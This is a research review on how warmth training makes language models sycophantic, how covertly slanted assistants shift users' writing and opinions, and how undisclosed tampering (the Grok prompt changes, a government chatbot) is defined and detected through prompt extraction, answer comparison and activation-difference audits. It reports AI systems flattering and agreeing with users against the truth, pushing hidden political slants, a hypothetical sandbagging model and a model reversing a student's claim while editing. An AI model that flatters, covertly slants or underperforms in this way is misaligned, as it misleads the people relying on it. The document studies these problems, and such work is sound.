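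Most of this would not have shown up on standard tests. Scores on MMLU and on mathematics problems hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

The University of Oxford's headline, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), is broader than the experiment supports. Ibrahim and colleagues compared models with copies retrained to be warm, and they say other ways of making a model warm may have different effects.

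### Whether warmth or retraining caused the errors

Any retraining can damage a model. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

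But training a model to sound cold also changes its style. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the comparison needs a copy trained on the same replies in their original tone. They fine-tuned two copies of each of three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, one with the original replies and one with warm rewrites. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points, on three tests that both teams used.

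| Test | Original replies | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 | −5.3 |

On these figures, training on the conversations caused the damage and warmth added nothing to it. But Shi and colleagues' tests were poorly suited to detecting the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues had found. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, while Ibrahim and colleagues scored free-form replies and, on the multiple-choice test MMLU, saw little change too. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test could hardly show an increase, because the models already sided with the user about 95% of the time before training.

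In a second, more informative experiment, Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 prompts that resembled the test questions and had GPT-4o answer them in two ways. One set of replies was always warm, while the other matched its tone to the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support, and firm for prompts that invited sycophancy. This time, the copies trained on warm replies lost at most 4 points on mathematics and common misconceptions, so a model can become warmer without losing much of its knowledge.

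The results were different for honesty under pressure, which one test measures by checking whether a pressured model contradicts what it says when asked plainly. All three warm copies did worse on this test than before, by 23, 9 and 13 points, and each scored below the copy trained on varied tones. The test has only 125 questions, so the smallest drop could be chance. Still, the pattern fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warm models do worst when a truthful answer means disagreeing with someone. Shi and colleagues are probably right that retraining causes much of the general loss, but their title is too strong.

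### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the same problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was meant to make the default personality "more intuitive and effective". The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began withdrawing the update the next day.

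OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the update's sycophancy to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this reward weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings could reward agreement because users sometimes approve of responses that agree with them.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it liked it, though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. Neither account reports an experiment that separates the effects of the various changes, so the thumbs-up explanation is plausible but unproven.

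### Where the agreement comes from

The link may exist because warmth and agreement occur together in training text. People soften hard truths to spare a friend's feelings, so steering a model towards friendly wording may also make it agree more, much as steering it towards a doctrine brings in other opinions.

The other explanation is that the fine-tuning examples contained agreement as well as warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as part of warmth, and they compared only 50 of GPT-4o's rewrites with the originals. If some of the other rewrites softened a correction, the models learned agreement directly from the examples.

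Results from prompting favour the first explanation, because a prompt can work without examples. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in a system prompt, accuracy on questions where the user stated a false belief fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning, and the instructions may themselves have encouraged validation.

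Kirk and colleagues' results with a steering vector are stronger evidence. The rate of sycophantic answers rose from 36.9% with strong steering away from relationship-seeking to 88.6% with strong steering towards it. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so damage from retraining can't be the cause. But they trained the vector on pairs of model-written replies, and if the friendlier reply in each pair also tended to agree more, the vector would also encode agreement.

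Shi and colleagues' varied-tone training supports the second explanation, since the copies whose training included firm replies did better on honesty. Their experiments with prompts gave mixed evidence. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply cut its general knowledge score from 73% to 62%, while telling it to save warmth for emotional content gave the best score of the eight prompts they tried. Even with the most effective prompt, the model sided with the user 89% of the time on the sycophancy test.

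Both explanations are probably partly true. A direct test would be to discard every rewrite that softened a correction and train again. If the warm models still agreed more than the originals, those rewrites could not be the whole cause.

Post-training may strengthen the link too. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer survey questions in the role of real respondents. The models tended to give kinder and more socially approved answers than the respondents did. On questions about avoiding harm, the average shift was about a quarter of a step on a four-point scale. Post-training increased this tendency in four of five sizes of Qwen2.5. But the models showed almost no shift in a category that Li and colleagues call emotional softening, so kind judgements and gentle feelings seem to be partly separate.

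The lean also limits how unpleasant a persona can be. Li and colleagues told three models to answer as selfish people who tolerate harm, but the models' answers on social approval, helping others and avoiding harm were still no less kind than the human average. A model asked to write as a callous speaker may therefore use callous wording but express kind judgements. The study used multiple-choice questions, so free writing could differ.

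Li and colleagues could correct the lean without retraining, by comparing the persona's answer probabilities with those for a respondent about whom the prompt says nothing:

$$P^*(a)\propto\frac{P(a\mid\text{persona})}{P(a\mid\text{neutral})^{\alpha}}$$

If the model gives the kinder of two answers a probability of 0.8 in both cases, an α of 0.5 corrects it to 0.67. In one Qwen model, that setting brought all six question categories close to the human baseline, while an α of 1 overshot it in several.

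### What a user gains from a warmer tone

Warm training makes models better at sounding supportive. In Shi and colleagues' first experiment, warm training raised Llama's score for counselling replies from 3.47 to 4.28, while training on the original replies lowered it to 3.25. A judge model gave these scores, so they measure how supportive the text looks rather than whether it helped anyone.

To measure the effect on people, Kirk and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Llama, ranging from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking. The participants talked with it about either personal matters or politics for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful.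 A moderate degree of relationship-seeking was the most popular.

Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood after a conversation slightly more than the others did, by 2.5 points, but this advantage shrank over the month. These versions' lead in engagement also fell, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. After four weeks, the researchers found no difference in emotional or social health.

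Participants became more attached to the warmer versions. Their sadness when the week's conversations ended was 6 points higher, and for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version, about one additional person came to want the model more while liking it less. Participants also rated AI as seeming 11 points more conscious, so people evidently treat tone as evidence that a model has feelings, even though it isn't.

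A user might reasonably want comfort without agreement, which current models have trouble providing. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models in 500 scenarios where a simulated user pressed the model over five exchanges. The models tended either to give in or, when told to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but leave open whether this would work.

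## How a slanted model affects the people who read and write with it

A slanted model can change what people believe and what they write, but either effect can occur without the other. A student may accept a suggested sentence she disagrees with, or she may reject every suggestion and still change her opinion after reading them. Researchers therefore have to measure beliefs and texts separately.

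### A writing assistant with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) started research on both effects with the experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word with the tab key.

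The assistant secretly favoured one side. Before each request, the program added a hidden instruction. For one group of participants, it told the model to explain why social media was good, and for the other, why it was bad. At first the model still followed participants who argued firmly for the opposite view, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. In a check, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

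A separate group of 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence of the finished posts. The writers answered a survey after the task.

| Assistant | Sentences saying social media is good | Sentences saying it is bad | Survey: good for society | Survey: not good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 36% | 35% | 33% |
| Favourable | 45% | 25% | 45% | 25% |
| Critical | 18% | 53% | 26% | 41% |

The share of participants who argued for the model's side rose from 28% to 45% in one comparison and from 36% to 53% in another. The paper describes them as about twice as likely to do so, but this refers to the odds.

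The posts moved by about 0.5 standard deviations. The survey answers moved by 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, so beliefs moved less than half as much as the writing did. If answers followed a bell curve, there would be a 56% chance that a random user of the favourable assistant thought better of social media than a random person who wrote alone, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

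Convenience explains some of the change in the posts, since people who finished in under 160 seconds were the most affected. But those who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.34 standard deviations, and participants on average wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. The comparison group had no assistant, so just having one could have had some effect. That can't explain the main result, because the two versions of the assistant moved people in opposite directions.

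It is less clear why beliefs changed. Jakesch and colleagues consider three explanations. The suggestions may have contained new arguments, people may have deferred to an apparent expert, or they may have inferred their opinion from what they had just written. The posts leaned towards the model's side from the first sentence, which is some evidence against gradual persuasion by argument. If people only inferred their views from their own text, those who rejected every suggestion should not have changed their minds.

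### Later experiments on opinions and decisions

A larger follow-up suggests that biased writing suggestions can shift people's views. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments with more than 2,500 people, which Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether felons should be allowed to vote. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who received biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the position the suggestions favored than those who did not. People who used none of the suggested text also moved toward that position.

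Participants chose whether to use the suggestions, so the ones who used none are not a random group. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the participants who used none started out further from the model's position than average, and the comparison probably understates how far they moved.

Seeing the suggestions is apparently enough to change people's views, but how they appear also matters. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), live suggestions shifted people's views more than the same arguments in a static list. One possible reason is that a live suggestion arrives while the writer is still deciding what to say.

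In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested conversation instead of autocomplete. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and gave each one a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a hidden liberal, conservative or neutral instruction. The neutral chatbot is a better baseline than no assistant. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage (which is harder to dissolve), before and after learning about them with the chatbot. In the other, they played a mayor dividing leftover funds among four services and revised their budget after talking with the chatbot.

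Participants changed their budgets substantially after conversations that averaged only five exchanges. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who talked with the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave 5.0 more to education. According to the paper's discussion, people shifted more when the chatbot shared their politics, but in the budget task the largest shifts came from chatbots on the opposing side, probably because people who already agree with a chatbot have less room to shift.

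The results for opinions were less consistent. The slanted chatbots' effects differed reliably from the neutral one's in five of eight comparisons. On subjects that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no detectable extra effect because the chatbot instructed to be neutral also moved people in both parties in the liberal direction.

In Fisher and colleagues' budget conversations, the three chatbots differed in which considerations they brought up. The conservative one emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised equity and vulnerable residents. Their persuasion techniques, as classified by GPT-4, did not differ reliably. A chatbot can slant its choice of considerations while making only true statements, so checking the facts would not reveal the slant.

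### Whether noticing the slant helps

Most people don't notice a model's slant. In the social media experiment, 80% of participants whose opinion matched the model's called its suggestions balanced and reasonable, as did 52% of those whose opinion it contradicted. In the 2026 experiments, roughly three-quarters did.

Warnings did not help either, though news reports describe them differently. Science News compares the warning to the standard disclaimer that a chatbot can make mistakes, which is too vague to alert anyone to a political slant. But Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team warned people specifically about bias, some before the task and some after it, and that "nothing helped".

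Fisher and colleagues found that about 54% of people who used a slanted chatbot noticed its bias unprompted, and that the chatbot influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that warns people about the bias, because the researchers didn't assign people to notice it and the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from noticing it. They also recommend teaching people about AI, because participants who said they knew more about it than most seemed less affected. This recommendation rests mainly on one result, among Democrats on subjects that conservatives support, and people who know about AI differ from others in many ways.

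As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks a model for help. Another idea is to show writers how much they are borrowing. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI suggestion wrote texts closer to it in wording, structure and sentiment, especially when the suggestion was a complete answer rather than an outline. A live display of the similarity helped them decide when to paraphrase, but a paraphrase can still repeat a borrowed opinion.

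### What happens to a text when a model edits it

The researchers in these experiments on belief slanted the models deliberately. An ordinary assistant has whatever slant its post-training produced, and that slant can enter the writing of people who only wanted tidier prose. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in three studies, reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*.

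In the first, 100 people each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of those 55 used it heavily, generating at least 40% of their text with it. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without the model. This increase is relative, so if 30% of people writing alone had stayed neutral, about 51% of heavy users would have.

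Compared with people who wrote alone, heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. But they were about as satisfied with their essays and reported just as much difficulty writing them. People who used the model only for information or advice gave ratings similar to those of people who wrote alone.

The researchers randomised only access to the model in what they call a randomised controlled trial. Participants chose how much to use it, and someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay. The increase in neutral essays could therefore partly reflect who chose to rely on the model, rather than the model's effect on them.

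The second study avoids this problem because its participants had already written their texts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students' changes were small and varied. The models replaced far more words, and all three made the essays more impersonal and more favourable to self-driving cars. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

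One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, reversed the reason to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the sentence no longer makes sense.

The third study examined reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The AI-text detector Pangram had classified 21% of the reviews as machine-written, although the rules forbade such reviews. The researchers chose about 9,000 papers that each had one human review and one machine-written review, so differences between papers can't explain the results. The machine-written reviews commented less on clarity and relevance and more on reproducibility and scalability. They also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with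 4.13 for the human reviews. The abstract gives the difference as "a full point", which is either wrong or refers to something else.

### Losing a recognisable voice

Software tests have found something similar to the heavy users' sense that the essay was not in their own voice. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained programs to identify writers from their blog posts, work emails or news articles, then had a small Qwen model rewrite other texts by the same people. The table shows how often the program most sensitive to style identified the right writer before and after a rewrite for clarity and professionalism.

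| | Possible authors | Original text | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Work email | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% |

The program could still identify journalists from rewritten articles because each had a regular subject, which also made them look easy to imitate. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash removed nearly as much of what identified the bloggers as the small model did. In a test with 20 bloggers, the program identified every author from eight original posts, but with rewritten posts it levelled off at about half, even when given more text.

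Most of the loss remained when the model was told to preserve the author's voice. Asking it to correct only grammar and spelling did much less damage. This is consistent with the reversed sentence about self-driving cars, because an editor can change a claim by moving two words without changing the writer's habits.

These results apply to software, and a friend might still recognise the writer from an anecdote or a private joke. Some people will also welcome the loss, such as an employee who wants to complain anonymously.

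An assistant that matches the writer's style could reduce the loss, but it may also make the writer less wary of its suggestions. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), 28% to 30% of the text in people's drafts was AI-generated. When the suggestions matched their own style, people accepted about five percentage points more of them and felt a stronger sense of ownership. If such an assistant also had a political slant, people might well mistake its opinions for their own, though the experiment did not test this.

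### Whether human writing is converging

If many people have their texts edited in the same direction, writing as a whole should become less varied. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, looked for this in more than 880,000 texts. Most were Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 to 2023 or 2024. For each month, the researchers measured how much the texts differed in complexity and what share an AI-text detector flagged.

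The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, found a fall in the *variance* of language complexity. This means that texts became more alike in complexity, which could happen even if the average text became more complex. Scimex's press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), misreports the finding by saying that the use of language models reduced complexity itself.

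Variance declined after ChatGPT's release in the Reddit stories, the abstracts and the news articles. In the first two, the share of AI text in earlier months also helped to predict later variance. This doesn't establish that AI text caused the decline, because something else could have driven both trends. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT, and the Reddit result is fragile because the test estimated separate effects for each of the previous 20 months from only 83 months of data. The news articles may have changed for some reason other than AI use. They showed the only reliable immediate drop at ChatGPT's release, when few reporters could have been using it, and their share of AI text did not predict the later decline.

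A controlled test supports a causal link between polishing text with a model and less varied writing. Sourati and colleagues had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. They report that variance fell by 21% to 50%, though it rose in one of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and source that they describe in detail.

To test whether polished writing still reveals its author's traits, researchers trained classifiers on texts by people whose age, sex, party, personality and moral values were known, then applied them to polished versions of those texts. Accuracy fell by about 0.06 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The classifiers were not much better than guessing on the originals, so this drop removed much of their advantage. For party, the score fell from 0.664 to 0.591, where guessing gives 0.490, a loss of 42% of the advantage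 over guessing. For age, the loss was 85%.

The classifiers also erred in a consistent direction, more often labelling the writers of polished texts as older, male, Democratic and less empathetic. A conservative who asks a model for smoother prose may therefore seem more liberal, at least to a classifier.

Part of the loss may come from the method. A classifier trained on unpolished text can fail on polished text even when clues to the author remain, because it was trained on different clues. The researchers partly address this by checking known links between words and traits within the polished texts, where many were no longer statistically significant. But some of these links had hardly weakened. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns, for example, fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which is poor evidence that the link disappeared.

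The study also concludes that polishing preserves meaning, which seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues. Both teams used programs that convert each text into a list of numbers and score how similar the lists are. This score can be high when a rewrite keeps the topic but reverses the claim, and it can fall when only the style changes. Neither team reports how often an edit made a text assert something its author had not meant. That count would be better evidence of whether polishing preserves meaning than either team's score.

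### How long the changes last

The experiments assign people at random to different versions of the assistant, so they can show that a slanted one causes a change, but they are short. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people minutes after a single writing task and thought the shift in opinion was probably temporary. Fisher and colleagues also measured only immediate effects. A half-point shift on a scale right after writing an essay is far from evidence of a changed vote, although Naaman points out that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an American election.

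Everyday use could have a smaller or larger effect than these experiments found. Most commercial assistants are less one-sided than the ones in these experiments, but people use them every day, and millions of people use the same one. The effect could grow with repeated exposure, or people could learn to ignore the suggestions.

Some evidence suggests that changes in writing persist after people stop using a model. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students worked on creative tasks for five days, some with ChatGPT and some without, and then all worked without it on the seventh and thirtieth days. The ChatGPT group's advantage in creativity disappeared as soon as they stopped using it, but their ideas remained more alike. One experiment with so few students doesn't establish the effect, but it is a reason to study it further.

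Trend data cover years, but they can't distinguish people whose own writing has changed from people who paste in a model's text. Someone who asks ChatGPT to polish every post may still write as before without it. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to collect unaided writing from the same people over time.

To study effects on beliefs, researchers would need to assign people to differently slanted assistants for weeks and test them again well after access ends. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial of warmer and colder chatbots suggests an experiment of this length is practical. A political version would raise a harder ethical problem, because participants could vote before researchers told them about the slant.

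## Undisclosed changes: what counts as tampering and how it is found

Almost every chatbot runs under constraints that its users have never read, and most of these are harmless. Tampering means imposing a constraint that the people who rely on the text do not know about but would want to.

Somebody would want to know about almost any undisclosed change, so counting a change as tampering on that basis requires a threshold. A reasonable threshold is whether a good share of the people who rely on the text would use it differently if they knew about the change. These people have some reason to care. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which human experts followed an AI agent's secret lean 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

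### Four cases

Suppose a bank's tone guide requires its chatbot to be brief and polite and to avoid slang. Customers don't know about the guide, but few would act differently if they did, so this isn't tampering. If the guide also barred the chatbot from mentioning the cheapest account, that would be tampering.

A novelist who fine-tunes a private model on her own books knows how she changed it, so nobody has tampered with her drafts. If the firm hosting the model secretly trained it to mention a brand of whisky, that would be tampering. Her readers may want to know that a machine drafted the book, but that is a question about authorship. The fine-tuning only makes the text more like her other books.

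A news summariser with a hidden slant is the clearest case of tampering. It counts as tampering even if every sentence is true, because people read the summary instead of the articles and can't notice what it leaves out.

Safety training is harder to classify. Most users know that assistants refuse some requests, but few know the rules. When a model refuses openly, the user learns that a constraint applies to their request. If a developer instead trained the model to give deliberately poor answers while appearing to try, users would have no such warning, and this would be tampering however good the developer's reasons were.

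### Who can impose a constraint

*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the developer's rules have the highest priority, followed by the instructions of the firm that deploys the model and then the user's preferences. People at one level often can't see what those at another have written. A firm can therefore be deceived too, and pass on a developer's slant without knowing it.

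Developers also control the weights, and a deploying firm may be able to fine-tune them. Outsiders can alter the data that others train on, or release an altered copy of a public model. Someone has published a version of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights, that puts finishing a task ahead of honesty and consent. Its name, "amoral-gpt-oss", indicates the change, but presenting the same weights as the ordinary model would be tampering.

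### Grok in 2025

The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies in public on the social network X, where anyone can take a screenshot of its answers.

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. The reasoning mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading it. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that an xAI engineer blamed an employee for the change and said the company had reversed it once users pointed it out.

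Someone changed the prompt again at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posted about, in replies about baseball, video games and a streaming service. The slant was mainly in the choice of subject, and some replies were hedged. One that Czopek quotes says that South African courts had called the idea imagined.

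The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. Chatbot answers normally vary, but Grok's replies about the attacks all made nearly the same points. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and that it appeared far more often than intended. Nearly two days after the change, xAI called it an "unauthorized modification", promised stricter reviews and said it would publish Grok's system prompts.

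If Golbeck is right, people noticed the change only because the instruction mistakenly affected questions unrelated to South Africa. Otherwise, they would probably have taken Grok's replies about South Africa for its usual answers.

The July episode was worse. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added instructions to Grok's public prompt telling it to treat media viewpoints as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and associated Jewish surnames with anti-white activism. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, says that Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from the prompt the same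 day. xAI also paused Grok's replies that evening.

xAI's own explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), blames other instructions. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update accidentally brought back a set of old ones, which stayed active for 16 hours. By experimenting with the prompt, the company traced the behaviour to three lines:

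- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should work out the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

According to xAI, these three lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had shown in a thread, including hate speech. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a reviewer could easily have approved them all.

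By this account, nobody at xAI intended the result, which affects how much blame the company deserves. But the episode still meets both conditions, because readers did not know about the old instructions and would have wanted to.

The episode also showed a weakness in xAI's new practice of publishing its prompts. The software developer Simon Willison found that the line about offending people was missing from the published history. He called the company's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically.

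### A government chatbot in 2026

On 29 September 2026, the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov. When asked that day about fraud in the 2020 election, it said official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome, which contradicts President Trump. A day later, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". It still contradicted Trump's claims about inflation.

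News reports differ on the cause. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, says it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The headline of Weissert's *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026) says the White House made the chatbot stop answering. Lotz's *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026) reports that some users got answers while others got refusals.

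Random sampling can produce different answers to the same question, but this refusal reads like a stock phrase. A new instruction that reached some users before others would explain the mixture of answers, though that is a guess. Users could not tell from the refusal whether anyone had ordered it, or who. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site.

### Comparing answers

Users can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its hidden prompt, as they did in February 2025. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and found reports of high success rates for prompt extraction. But extraction can't reveal a slant that is in the model's weights rather than its prompt, and AI-text detectors miss fine-tuned prose.

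A more general method is to put the same questions to the suspect model and to an unaltered reference model. KL divergence gives a rough idea of how many questions this takes, because it is also the average evidence that one answer provides to an auditor who knows both output distributions. If the auditor starts with even odds, then after $n$ answers from an altered model the odds that it is altered are typically about

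$$e^{\,nD}$$

to 1, where $D$ is the divergence in nats. Raising the share of psychoanalytic answers about a dream from 30% to 80% gave a divergence of 0.53 nats. Ten answers then provide 5.3 nats, or odds of about 200 to 1.

That assumes the auditor asks about dreams. If only one question in a thousand triggers the constraint, the average evidence per question falls to 0.00053 nats, and reaching the same confidence takes 10,000 questions. A real auditor would need even more because they do not know the altered distribution in advance. A slant in replies about baseball is therefore easy to catch, but one confined to replies about a single bill in Congress could go unnoticed for a long time.

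Outsiders also rarely have the unaltered version of a commercial model, but they can sometimes use a different setting of the same product as the reference. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the November midterms. Each user asked the same election questions twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies rated every answer for partisan slant. Repeating the questions under each setting shows how much the answers vary by chance. The audit looked for personalisation rather than tampering, but the same design would work for any hidden feature that users can switch off.

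### Traces of fine-tuning in the activations

An auditor who has the weights can look inside the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even when it processes unrelated text. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on $N$ = 10,000 random web texts and, at a middle layer, averaged the difference for each of the first five tokens:

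$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right]$$

The texts have no common subject, so the average difference mostly keeps what the fine-tuned model adds to all of them. To interpret this difference, the researchers converted it into the words it most resembles, which included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for a model trained to love cats. They also added an enlarged copy of it to the activations while the model wrote, as in steering. When the cat model was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response mentioned "cozy cat coffee".

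They then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Most of the models had learned false facts from invented documents. Others gave bad medical or financial advice, or hid a secret word in a guessing game. For comparison, some agents could only ask both versions of a model the same questions.

| What the agent had | Found the broad aim | Found most of the details |
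|---|---|---|
| Answers to 50 questions of its own | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no questions of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |

The broad aim is a low standard. For a model trained on false baking advice, an agent could meet it by saying the training was about baking, without noticing that the advice was wrong. Fine-tuning had altered all 33 models, so the percentages don't show how often the method would wrongly flag an unaltered model.

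The method also has several limitations. It requires the weights of both the suspect model and an earlier version, although in tests on two models the base version worked about as well as the immediate predecessor. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly hides the trace. When Minder, Dumas and colleagues added 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 training documents, the trace became much weaker, and when they used equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. The added text sometimes made the models learn the false facts less well, so hiding the tampering can also make it less effective. Broad training, such as ordinary post-training, leaves little or no trace.

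Changing a system prompt doesn't alter the model's weights, so an auditor who ran this test on Grok's weights in May 2025 would have found nothing.

### Auditing for named traits

Persona vectors let an auditor test for traits chosen in advance. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* used them to profile 53 traits, including empathy, sycophancy and hyperbole, in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100, first in ordinary replies and then under steering. A trait is "natural" if it scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds at most 10 points. It is "steerable" if it scores below 70 without steering and steering adds at least 10 points. It is "intractable" if steering barely raises the score or the model does not write the examples needed to build a vector.

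A full test took about ten hours of computing per trait. A shortcut that mostly relies on scores for ordinary replies to 20 to 40 questions gave the same label as the full test for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss. The paper did not try to detect tampering. An auditor could profile a model before and after an update and look for traits that had become natural, but the paper leaves open whether a model's profile stays the same after fine-tuning.

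Another limit is the list of 53 traits, which includes no political leanings, so this audit would not test for the summariser's slant. A failed test also does not prove that a trait is absent. gpt-oss refused to write examples of an "evil" persona, so the researchers could not use it to build a vector. They built one from the amoral copy instead, and adding it to the original model raised the average score for evil to about 62. As the judge, gpt-oss was grading its own replies.

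### Why clean data is not enough

Someone with access to the training data might hope to find a slant by reading it. But sober answers about economics that passed OpenAI's screening still shifted a model's politics, and data can be far more innocent than that. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it as follows:

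1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the prompt about cats, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names the cat more often than before.

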